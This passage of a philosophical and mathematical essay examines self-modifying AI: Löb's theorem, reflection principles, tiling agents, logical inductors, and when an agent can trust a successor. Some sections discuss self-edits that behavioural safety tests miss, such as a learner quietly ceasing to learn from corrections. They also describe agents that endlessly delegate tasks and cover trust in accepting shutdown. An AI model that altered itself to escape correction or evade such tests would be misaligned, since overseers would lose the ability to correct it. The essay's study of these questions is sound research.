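A strong modification doesn't always make a system lose its identity. In a system with four parts, for example, U could swap the first with the second and the third with the fourth, while R equals D. U moves every part, so the modification is strong. But the first two parts together still occupy the first two places, and the projection onto this pair commutes with U, D and R. The modification is therefore also weak, and the system keeps an unconditional criterion of identity.

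The step from superintelligence to strong self-modification is also doubtful. Perrier reasons that a maximally adaptable system must be able to act on all its components, but such a system need not change them all in one update. A shipowner can replace every plank over many years while leaving most of the ship alone each year. Perrier accepts that some existing systems leave part of their structure fixed, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code.

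Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, ask whether people can still correct a system after it has modified itself. They divide a learner into five parts that self-edits can change: what it can represent, how it updates, which self-edits it accepts, its memory, and what it treats as reward. They argue that tests of current behaviour can miss changes to the first three.

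Suppose the chess program reduces its adjustment after a loss from a tenth of a point to a ten-thousandth. It will play its next game exactly as it would have without the edit, but it has almost stopped learning from its losses.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment adds little support for their argument. They compared a classifier that stopped training at a fixed limit with one trained to more than twice that limit. The two were about equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. After the same corrective training, their scores on held-out correction data rose by 0.0050 and 0.0044. The difference between these gains is much smaller than their reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033. Neither classifier edited itself, and Wang and colleagues present the study only as a toy illustration. Their argument is better supported by the fact that two programs can make the same moves now but learn differently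 later.

### Promises, responsibility and safety assessments

A promise is useful because it still binds people after they change their minds. If a builder agrees to repair a roof and then realises that she has underestimated the work, she still owes the repair, even if she no longer wants the job. Promises therefore have to depend on something like continuity. But continuity is a poor guide to who owes the work if an artificial agent agrees to do a job and its owner then copies it. Both copies continue the agent that made the agreement, but the customer needs the job done only once. It would be simpler to hold the owner to the agreement.

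Responsibility also depends on why we are asking about it. If a company's program gives harmful advice, the company can't escape paying for the damage by correcting the program and calling it a new one, because the company is still the same. To prevent further harm, we need to know whether the program still has the fault. A correction may remove it, and restoring an old backup may bring it back.

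Whether a safety assessment of the old version covers the new one depends on what the assessors examined and whether the change could affect it. If they prove that the chess program never makes an illegal move, using only facts about the routine that generates moves, the proof covers every table the program might have. If they instead find that the program wins 60 of 100 test games with knights valued at 3, they might reasonably expect a similar score with knights at 2.9, but they have not tested that version. Neither result covers a version with a new move generator.

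Wang and colleagues also suggest giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes in response. Assessors could repeat this test after each self-edit. An agent might also assess a change before making it. In a design from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), the agent approves a self-modification only if it can find a suitable proof. In each case, assessors need to specify which changes their result allows for, because even a program with the same code and goal may have lost the property they tested.

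## Can a reasoner vouch for its own reasoning?

Someone who proves that a chess program never makes an illegal move relies on her methods of proof, and so does a program that uses proofs to assess changes to itself. Both would benefit from a guarantee that their methods prove only true statements.

Logicians state such a guarantee as a reflection principle. As before, Prov(A) is the arithmetical sentence stating that the theory T proves A. The local reflection principle for T consists of every sentence of the form

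Prov(A) → A,

where A is a sentence in T's language and the arrow means "if … then". If A is the absurdity 0 = 1, this amounts to Con(T), which a consistent T can't prove by Gödel's second theorem. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb worked out which of the other instances T can prove.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves Prov(p) → p, then T proves p.

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who works in Peano arithmetic (PA) and has no proof of the conjecture might still want to say that if PA proves it, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this conditional statement only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

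The derivation uses three provability conditions, which hold for PA and for stronger theories whose axioms a machine can list.

- If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

Now suppose that T proves Prov(p) → p.

1. The lemma that supplies Gödel sentences also supplies a sentence L for which T proves "L if and only if (Prov(L) → p)". In effect, L says "if I am provable, then p".
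2. So T proves L → (Prov(L) → p). By the first condition, T also proves that this sentence is provable.
3. Applying the second condition twice, T proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(p)).
4. By the third condition, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). Combining this with step 3, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(p).
5. T proves Prov(p) → p by supposition, so it proves Prov(L) → p.
6. By step 1, this is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
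7. By the first condition, T proves Prov(L).
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves p.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves p also proves "if p is provable in this theory, then p". A consistent theory therefore proves this conditional for exactly the sentences p that it already proves. The logician Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner with this limitation "modest", as Ahrenbach (2024) notes in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*.

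Löb's theorem is closely related to Gödel's second theorem. If PA doesn't prove p, then PA plus not-p is consistent. If PA did prove Prov(p) → p, this larger theory would prove that PA doesn't prove p. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

T can still vouch for its proofs one at a time. For each particular number n, it proves "if n codes a proof of p, then p". If n does code such a proof, T proves p, and if it doesn't, T can verify that by calculation. But T can't in general prove the single statement that this holds for every n.

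This gap could hinder a machine that acts on proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) adapts several examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. In one, a machine may perform an action only after it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. The machine can conclude Prov(A) but not A, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the result is not in doubt. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can't act.

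Weaver describes two cases in which letting the machine act on Prov(A) as well as on A isn't enough. The machine might prove "A or Prov(A)" without proving either half. Or it might need the general sentence "for every n, A(n)" but prove only that each instance is provable.

No consistent theory T that contains Peano arithmetic (PA) can always infer a general sentence from the fact that it proves every instance. T can prove that, for every number n, it proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n codes no such proof, T can prove this by checking n, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

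Löb's theorem can also be useful when proving a sentence would help to make it true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player in this game does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, PA can verify that if there is a PA proof that both cooperate, each will find the proof it needs and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, and they do.

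Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He assumed that a theory can verify a proof of a given length with another proof whose length is at most proportional to that length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound is enough. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the shortest proof of p can be than a given proof of Prov(p) → p. An explicit answer would help determine how long two FairBots need to search.

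### Adding the missing trust from outside

People who believe that PA's axioms are true can add Con(PA) as a new axiom, then add the consistency statement of the enlarged theory, and so on. In his 1938 dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (published in 1939), Turing studied what happens if this process continues beyond all the finite stages.

Mathematicians number these stages with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Stage ω, the first after all the finite ones, contains everything that any finite stage proves. It can't prove its own consistency either, so stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent. The process continues through ω + 2 and so on to ω + ω, which combines everything before it, and then further. Turing asked whether every problem has a solution at some stage.

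We can also add a reflection principle at each stage instead of a consistency statement. Local reflection is one option. Uniform reflection is stronger and consists of the sentences

for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x),

where φ is any arithmetical formula. It licenses the step that Weaver's machine couldn't take, from the provability of every instance to the general sentence.

To write down the consistency statement for stage ω, we need a finite description of its infinitely many axioms. We can use a program that lists the earlier stages in order, and its text serves as a notation for ω. Many programs list the same stages, and each gives a different arithmetical sentence meaning "stage ω is consistent". These sentences can differ in strength even though they are about the same theory.

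Turing's completeness result concerns Π₁ sentences, which state that every number has a particular property that a machine can check. Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA) are examples. Turing proved that for any true Π₁ sentence, there is a notation for ω + 1 along which repeated local reflection, starting from PA, proves the sentence (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*).

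If Goldbach's conjecture is true, we could settle it one stage after ω just by repeatedly asserting that our theories are trustworthy, incredible as that seems. Adding consistency statements alone is enough to show how this works.

1. Write a program that lists theories. As long as every even number it has checked is the sum of two primes, it lists the ordinary finite stages in order.
2. Let U be the combination of all the theories the program lists. If the program ever finds an exception to the conjecture, it lists the theory U plus Con(U) from then on. The recursion theorem allows the program to refer to its own list in this way.
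3. If the conjecture is false, U therefore contains Con(U). It proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if Con(U), then Goldbach's conjecture is true".
4. The next stage adds Con(U), so it proves the conjecture.

None of these steps depends on whether the conjecture is true. If it is true, the program never finds an exception, U is the ordinary stage ω, and the proof is sound. If it is false, U is inconsistent and the same steps derive a falsehood. We would have to know that the conjecture is true to know that the program's text is a genuine notation for ω, so the choice of notation already contains the answer, and adding consistency statements only lets us derive it.

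Turing conjectured that local reflection would eventually prove every true arithmetical sentence. The logician Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. We can see why it fails by considering any sentence A and any stage T. If T proves A, then Prov(A) → A follows from T. If T doesn't prove A, then "T does not prove A" is a true Π₁ sentence, and Prov(A) → A follows from that. So however long we continue, we prove only what already follows from PA and the true Π₁ sentences, and some arithmetical truths don't follow from these.

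Feferman proved, however, that Turing's conjecture holds for uniform reflection. Every true arithmetical sentence can be proved by starting from PA and repeating uniform reflection along some ordinal notation. His construction never goes beyond the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler proof in which the notation again supplies the answer. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering that has no endless descending sequence if and only if φ is true. Adding uniform reflection along this ordering produces a theory that proves φ. The theory proves φ even if φ is false, but then the ordering has an endless descending sequence and so isn't a notation for any ordinal. Each stage in that sequence adds the claim that the stages below it are reliable, and there is no first stage to support the rest.

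They also find how many stages are needed if the notation can be any computable ordering that PA proves is linear. For example, ω + 1 stages are enough to prove every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", where the rest is something a machine can check. Since even complicated sentences need so few stages, the number of stages doesn't measure how hard a sentence is to prove. It becomes a useful measure if we allow only natural notations.

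One way to try to avoid the trick is to fix one notation for each ordinal in advance. The theory built from any single notation can't prove every true Π₁ sentence, because a machine can list its axioms and so Gödel's theorem applies to it. Feferman showed that uniform reflection does prove every arithmetical truth along some paths that supply notations for all the computable ordinals. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that no formula that merely asserts the existence of a set of numbers with some arithmetical property can define such a path, so no program could follow one.

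### Good and Lucas on the ladder

I. J. Good used these stages against Lucas. In *Human and Machine Logic*, first published in 1967, Good (2003) imagines a human operator who prints the Gödel sentence that a programmed computer can't. Good calls this victory hollow, because a second computer that carries out Gödel's construction could replace the operator. With a suitable program, the original computer could even print the theorems of all the finite stages by working through them in rotation.

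Good argues that if minds have an advantage over machines, it must be that they can continue further through the ordinals. He believed that a well enough written program could count as far as any person. Someone might object that people can always improve a given program. Good answers that if the objector describes how, a programmer can automate the improvement, and if not, the objector has not made a case.

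Good is right that every such program eventually stops making progress, because if a program lists only genuine notations, some computable ordinal lies beyond all of them. He has not proved that people stop too, so that claim remains a conjecture.

Lucas needs the opposite conjecture, that for any such program, a person could recognise a notation beyond its reach. The results of Turing and Feferman don't support this. A person can't use the notation that proves Goldbach's conjecture without first knowing that the conjecture is true. In general, recognising that an ordering has no endless descending sequence can be as hard as settling any arithmetical question. Turing said that this recognition requires intuition, unlike the mechanical steps of a proof. People easily recognise notations for small ordinals such as ω + ω, but they need long and sometimes disputed arguments for much larger ones.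 This makes Good's conjecture more plausible.

Lucas agrees in his reply, *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder* (2003), that a contest of one-upmanship would end in a draw. But he says he is playing a "matching game" about whether one specified machine is equal to one particular person, so a second computer is irrelevant.

But the program that Good describes, like a machine with a Gödelizing operator, goes through all the finite stages while its code stays the same. It outputs exactly the theorems of stage ω, so it never prints the statement that stage ω is consistent. If Lucas knows that stage ω is consistent, he can use that statement to deny that he is the program, but not to show that each stage is a different machine.

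When Lucas accepts Con(PA), he also goes beyond what PA proves. Some philosophers argue that anyone who accepts PA is already entitled to accept Con(PA).

### Does accepting a theory commit us to its reflection principle?

It would be strange to accept every axiom of PA and agree that its rules preserve truth, but doubt that everything it proves is true. Feferman and others have therefore thought that anyone who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to its reflection principle. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, show that this commitment follows from two assumptions.

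The first assumption, invariance, is that if a fast mechanical procedure provably turns every proof from one set of arithmetical axioms into a proof from another, then accepting the second set carries all the commitments of accepting the first. The second is that if we can prove, using very weak arithmetic, that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, then accepting the axioms commits us to the general claim that the formula holds for every number.

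1. Choose any formula φ. For all numbers n and m, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ(m), then φ(m)", because it can check each proof separately.
2. Add all these sentences to T as axioms and call the result T′. T already proved each of them, and a fast procedure turns proofs in T′ into proofs in T. By invariance, anyone who accepts T has all the commitments of someone who accepts T′.
3. Every numerical instance of "if x codes a proof of φ(y), then φ(y)" is an axiom of T′. By the second assumption, accepting T′ commits us to this sentence for all x and y, which is uniform reflection for φ.
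4. So accepting T commits us to it too.

Łełyk and Nicolai note that neither assumption is enough alone. The first, invariance, holds if a theory's commitments are just its own theorems. The second can hold without adding new arithmetical theorems, at least for theories such as PA whose axioms follow a suitable pattern. So a critic has to reject only one of them.

Invariance seems easier to reject. Suppose someone accepts T because its axioms are obvious to her. The new axioms in T′ are not obvious in the same way, since most concern proofs far too long for her to read. She can accept them all at once by reasoning that T proves each one and that T proves only truths. But then she has already used the reflection principle she was supposed to derive.

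Another objection is that the commitment can be too strong. Primitive recursive arithmetic is much weaker than PA and allows induction only for properties we can check by calculation. Adding uniform reflection to it produces all of PA. Someone may accept the weaker theory because it deals only with finite calculations, and reject PA because it goes further. It seems wrong to tell her she was committed to PA all along. A defender could reply that she accepts every theorem of her theory but not the theory as a whole, though accepting a theory would then require more than it first appeared to.

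Even if there is such a commitment, it doesn't make the reflection principle true. People who accepted naive set theory were committed to its reliability in the same sense, and the theory was inconsistent. The argument may persuade someone who already trusts PA to accept Con(PA), but it doesn't reassure anyone who doubts PA.

Łełyk and Nicolai also repeat the argument through transfinite stages, so that accepting each theory leads to a stronger one. Someone who follows their argument still has to know that the notation for these stages is genuine. A program could follow the same policy by adding uniform reflection for whatever theory it currently accepts. If accepting a theory justifies this step for a person, it is hard to see why a program would need an extra part to take it, or would become a different system by doing so.

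### Trusting oneself without a full proof

Since a consistent theory can't prove its own reflection principle, logicians and AI researchers have looked for weaker forms of self-trust.

Weaver adds a new predicate, "assertible", to arithmetic. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. One axiom scheme states that if A, then A is assertible. The system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and so is the statement that it is consistent. If we let the machine with the assistant act whenever it proves that A is assertible, the machine no longer has to check the assistant's proof. It can also act on "A or Prov(A)", and on a proof that every instance of a general sentence is provable.

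In exchange, Weaver has to give up the general principle that assertible sentences are true. To see why, let L be the sentence "L is not assertible".

1. If L, then L is assertible by Weaver's axiom, but L states that it isn't. So not-L.
2. Suppose that every assertible sentence is true. Since L is false, it isn't assertible.
3. But this is what L states, so L is true. This contradicts step 1.

The system also can't use the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so it can't assume that a sentence is either assertible or not. Weaver shows that if the arithmetic he started with is true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible. The machine's designers still need other grounds for trusting that arithmetic.

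Ahrenbach applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Many of these include positive introspection, the principle that if you know something, you know that you know it. This principle corresponds to the third provability condition, and the same logics satisfy the other two. If they also allow self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. Logics of knowledge usually include the principle that whatever you know is true, which together with Löb's theorem implies that you know everything.

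Ahrenbach therefore drops positive introspection. In one of his logics, you believe something only if you don't believe that you fail to know it. Lucas, by contrast, relies on positive introspection in his account of conscious beings. If a mind with positive introspection also follows the other provability conditions and can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to it, so it can't believe in its own consistency without believing a contradiction.

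But dropping positive introspection isn't enough to protect knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the principle that whatever you know is true and the rule that you know every theorem. Let S be the sentence "I do not know S".

1. If I know S, then S is true, so I don't know S. Therefore I don't know S.
2. But this is what S states, so I have proved S.
3. I know every theorem, so I know S. This contradicts step 1.

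This argument never uses positive introspection, so more than that principle must be dropped from a logic of knowledge with self-referential sentences. The argument doesn't work for belief, because beliefs can be false.

Other researchers replace proof with probability. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, describing it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define its own truth. The result concerns a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. Under the researchers' reflection principle, if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b".

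G is the sentence "P(G) is less than one half". If P(G) were below one half, say 0.4, P would assign G probability 1. If P(G) were above one half, say 0.6, P would assign G probability 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) must be exactly one half. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and does the same for any narrower range around one half. But it assigns probability one half to G, the false statement that P(G) is less than one half.

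Under this approach, P can know its own probabilities to any precision but not always exactly. Christiano and his co-authors prove that such a function exists but don't give a way to compute it. *How to express self-referential probability* instead assigns some self-referential sentences only upper and lower bounds on their probability.

Random answers can also handle programs that do the opposite of what is predicted about them. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that may query that same oracle, such as whether a machine will print 1 with probability greater than one half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses these oracles in a theory of learning agents, gives the example of a machine that queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes or no with equal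 probability, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle's rules allow a random answer in this borderline case. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, though no ordinary program can compute all their answers.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. A logical inductor assigns sentences prices between 0 and 1, which serve as probabilities, and updates them each day as a slow process supplies more proofs. Its defining condition, as Levine explains, is that no trader who chooses trades by a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at these prices.

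Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor comes to trust its own later judgement. Suppose the inductor doesn't know today what price it will give a sentence next year. Conditional on that price being above 0.8, its price for the sentence today is at least about 0.8. Roughly speaking, if the inductor kept ignoring its expected future prices, a trader could make money from the difference. The inductor uses the same pricing method for sentences about its own future prices as for ordinary mathematical sentences, so it doesn't need a separate monitor.

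This guarantee holds only in the long run, and there is no general limit on how long the approximation takes to become good. Computing the prices also takes far too long for practical use. The guarantee is much weaker than a reflection principle, because the inductor treats its later prices only as better estimates than its present ones.

A logical inductor that receives proofs from PA gains confidence in PA's consistency. If PA is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to "PA has no proof of a contradiction within today's length limit" approaches 1, for any computable limit that grows from day to day. If PA proves only truths, the probability it assigns to Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The trading condition doesn't determine how close to 1 that value is.

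## Can an agent vouch for what it would become?

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later estimates, but an agent that rewrites itself also has to decide whether to trust its successor's actions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent tiles if it approves a successor like itself, which approves another like itself, and so on.

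### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls the valves of a chemical plant. It changes a valve only after proving that the change is safe, meaning that the pressure will stay below a fixed limit. Its proofs use a theory T, which consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and a description of the plant. The engineers offer it a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory but finds proofs faster. The program treats installing the successor like any other action, so it must first prove that the successor will never do anything unsafe.

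1. The controller reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will make a change only if T proves that the change is safe.
2. It still has to prove that every change the successor makes is safe.
3. The missing step is the statement "if T proves that a change is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a given change only if it can already prove that the change is safe.

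The controller can therefore take this step for every possible change only if T already proves that every change is safe, in which case the plant hardly needs a controller. The controller could instead work out the successor's proofs in advance and check them, but then it would gain nothing from the successor's speed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require a tiling agent to approve its successor on general grounds, without predicting exactly what it will do, which they call the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

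The obstacle would remain if the successor were an exact copy of the controller, or if the controller needed to prove that it was safe to leave itself running overnight. So the obstacle doesn't depend on whether the successor counts as the same system, and Lucas can't explain it by saying that a corrected machine becomes a different one.

### Running out of theories

The controller can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA plus the description of the plant. Let T₁ be T₀ plus uniform reflection for T₀, which states that whatever T₀ proves is true. Adding uniform reflection for T₁ to T₁ gives T₂, and the same step takes T₂ to T₃.

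1. A controller that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because T₃ includes the statement that T₂ proves only truths.
2. The T₂ controller can approve a successor that uses T₁.
3. The T₁ controller can approve a successor that uses T₀.
4. The T₀ controller can still change valves, but it has no reflection principle with which to approve another T₀ controller.

The T₀ controller could continue for a while with finite fragments of PA, which PA can vouch for, but the successors would keep getting weaker. Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end. A controller that uses stage ω can vouch for every finite stage, so its designers don't have to fix the number of successors beforehand. But if its first successor uses stage 1,000, the line reaches T₀ after at most a thousand more. The line also ends from any higher starting stage, because no sequence of ordinals can descend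 forever.

Each successor may find proofs faster than the one before, but it can prove fewer things. If only T₃ proves that some emergency change is safe, the T₂ controller will never make that change. This might not matter in a chemical plant, where safety proofs probably need little beyond ordinary calculation, but it is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to keep improving indefinitely.

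### Lines of successors that never end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line forever without letting any theory fall below a chosen strength.

One construction makes each agent's trust in the next conditional. For a suitable class of sentences, agent n's theory includes the statement "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever the theory of agent n + 1 proves is true". Each agent can check its own number, find that it codes no such proof, and approve the next agent. But proving that no number codes such a proof would prove that set theory is consistent. An agent can therefore approve its successors one at a time without being able to prove, in a single statement, that the whole line is trustworthy.

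In the other construction, all the agents use the same theory, which includes a number κ but doesn't specify its value. If the theory proves a statement about κ, an agent may infer only the same statement about κ − 1. The guarantee weakens by one at every step, but no agent can calculate when it will run out without knowing κ.

Researchers have also looked for environments that make tiling easier. Soares and Benja Fallenstein proved that certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove that their environment has some basic convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on that proof by showing that causal graphs (diagrams of which variables directly influence which others) provide such an environment if they have a particular structure. The result is useful only if the agent can prove that its surroundings have this structure, which would be hard outside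 a simulation.

### Weaver's alternative

Weaver applies his notion of assertibility to successors in two ways. In the simpler one, the original controller keeps control of the valves and uses the successor only to find proofs, like the assistant in his earlier example. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean keeping the code that acts unchanged and letting the program edit the rest, but then the code that acts can never improve.

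Weaver's more ambitious version lets successors act, but weakens what each agent must prove. A goal is assertible to degree 2 if it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on for higher degrees. Agent M₁ may act if it can prove that acting makes its goal assertible to degree κ₁. Its successor M₂ has a corresponding number κ₂, and an axiom states that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

1. M₁ proves that M₂ will act only if the theory proves that the action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂.
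2. M₁ can also prove that whatever the theory proves is assertible. So it proves that if M₂ acts, it is assertible that the goal is assertible to degree κ₂.
3. This makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which is κ₁. If M₁ can also prove that M₂ will act in some way, it may activate M₂.

M₂ can approve M₃ by the same argument, and so on, while all the agents keep the same theory. But κ₁, κ₂ and the rest can't all be ordinary counting numbers, because repeatedly subtracting 1 from a counting number eventually reaches zero. The axioms are consistent because any finite selection of them can hold at once. Weaver accepts that this is a nonstandard solution and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

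The proof also seems to allow endless delegation. M₁ has to know that M₂ will do something, but activating M₃ counts. M₂ could leave the work to M₃, which could leave it to M₄, and each agent would have permission even if none ever achieved the goal. Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever because it can always prove that a later version will do it. This problem is more serious than the strange numbers because an agent can satisfy Weaver's licensing rule without getting anything done.

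### From proof to expected utility

An agent could compare how well it expects to do with and without a change, instead of requiring proof that its successor will always be right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this fact to prove some simple tiling results, which they present as mathematical sketches.

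They define trust as not wanting to interfere. One agent trusts another, relative to a given set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of them. The two can be separate agents or the same agent at different times. A person would trust an AI system in this sense if she didn't want to change its decisions. An AI system that trusted people would not want to interfere when they tried to modify it or shut it down.

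Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. In a standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

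Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After the coin lands heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that reasons only from its present knowledge will refuse. If such an agent heard about the game before the toss, it would do better to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it doesn't need to change.

In Dai's later version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, covering every possible observation, in one calculation. Demski and colleagues can prove tiling for this version in a few lines if the environment is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. Instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and later behave exactly as the rewired robot would have. In a fair environment it would do equally well either way, so the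 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent never has to trust its later judgement, because it has already chosen all its actions.

Dai's original version chooses one action at a time, which leaves room for trust but also for coordination failures. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red twice, although it would have gained by rewriting itself to press green.

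Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as its own choice. They admit that this nearly assumes that the agent trusts itself. Their main theorem replaces this assumption with more detailed ones. The theorem needs five assumptions for an agent that acts on Monday and again on Friday, and could modify itself on Monday to force a particular action on Friday.

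- A self-modification changes the agent's response to only one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Forcing Friday's action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then taking the same action anyway.
- The agent values leaving Friday's choice to its own calculation of the best joint plan at least as highly as the best plan it could specify on Monday.
- The agent is certain that the action it would choose on Friday alone is also Friday's part of the best joint plan.
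- The agent knows that it will follow the same decision rule on Friday, though it may not know which action the rule will select.

The proof combines them in order. Modifying itself on Monday to force a Friday action is worth the same to the agent as taking a Monday action that modifies nothing and then that Friday action, so it can't be worth more than the best joint plan for the two days. The agent values leaving the Friday part of that plan until Friday at least as highly, and it expects to carry out that part without being forced. So some Monday action that leaves Friday's choice open is at least as good as the self-modification.

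This satisfies the Vingean principle to a degree, because the agent trusts its future choice on the basis of its decision rule without knowing what the choice will be. But the assumption about leaving the choice to Friday is very strong. Suppose our chess program can fix its reply to a certain position in advance, and calculates that the best fixed reply would win 60 per cent of games. The assumption requires it to expect to win at least as often if it decides when it reaches the position. If it expects to win only 55 per cent that way because it might blunder, it has a good reason to fix the reply now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

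They also acknowledge that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's framework for self-referential probability could supply these consistently, but no computer could run it. They expect future theorems to relax the limit of one changed response, though perhaps not entirely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because it will never see all the consequences.

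The theorem also doesn't rule out self-modification when an agent is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents does cover such changes.

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. But ordinary actions can also alter an agent, and their effects are rarely certain. A robot that carries a bucket of water might spill it on its own circuits, and a program that downloads a large file might fill the memory it needs for its next calculation. In *Communication & Trust* (2025), Demski therefore assumes that the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its computation. He regards the paper as an incremental improvement, but it does remove the need to decide which actions count as self-modification, a distinction that depended on the modeller's choices in earlier models.

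### Why logical inductors are harder

A more realistic agent would have limited time to think, so logical inductors are an obvious replacement for the ideal reasoners in these theorems. So far, Demski and colleagues have only conjectured conditions that might give a good tiling theorem for updateless inductors.

One difficulty is that an updateless agent relies on its initial probabilities, while an inductor's initial prices can be almost anything because it hasn't yet had time to reason. Keeping every commitment that looks good at those prices would be foolish, so the agent should use its later reasoning when that helps. Demski and colleagues illustrate this by changing Omega's game. The coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

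If Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done after the same practice tosses, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the coin's bias and pay on heads if it puts the probability of heads below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent could have seen in practice, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay as if the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues want an inductor to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but they don't yet know how to make it do so.

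It is also unclear what should count as an observation. An inductor's prices change as it thinks, even if it learns nothing new about the world. Demski and colleagues therefore want its policy to specify an action for each complete state of its beliefs. But a sentence listing all its current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced, so the inductor has no probabilities for the states its policy must cover. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this size problem, but it still needs a sensible way to estimate what would happen if it acted differently in those states.

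Eisenstat has also proved a limited tiling result for inductors without the updateless part. Under certain assumptions, an inductor eventually expects no gain from handing over its choices to another efficient program for a fixed number of steps. However, the inductor must work out that program's actions in advance, so the result doesn't show how to trust a more capable successor. It also doesn't extend to ever longer periods, because each additional step relies on another approximation, and all of them have to be accurate at once. An inductor gets no feedback on rewrites it never tries, so it may never discover that it has misjudged one.

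Demski has since turned to a problem closer to the work of AI companies. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, describes a model with two inductors that update in the ordinary way. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other.

### Can a test recognise every improvement?

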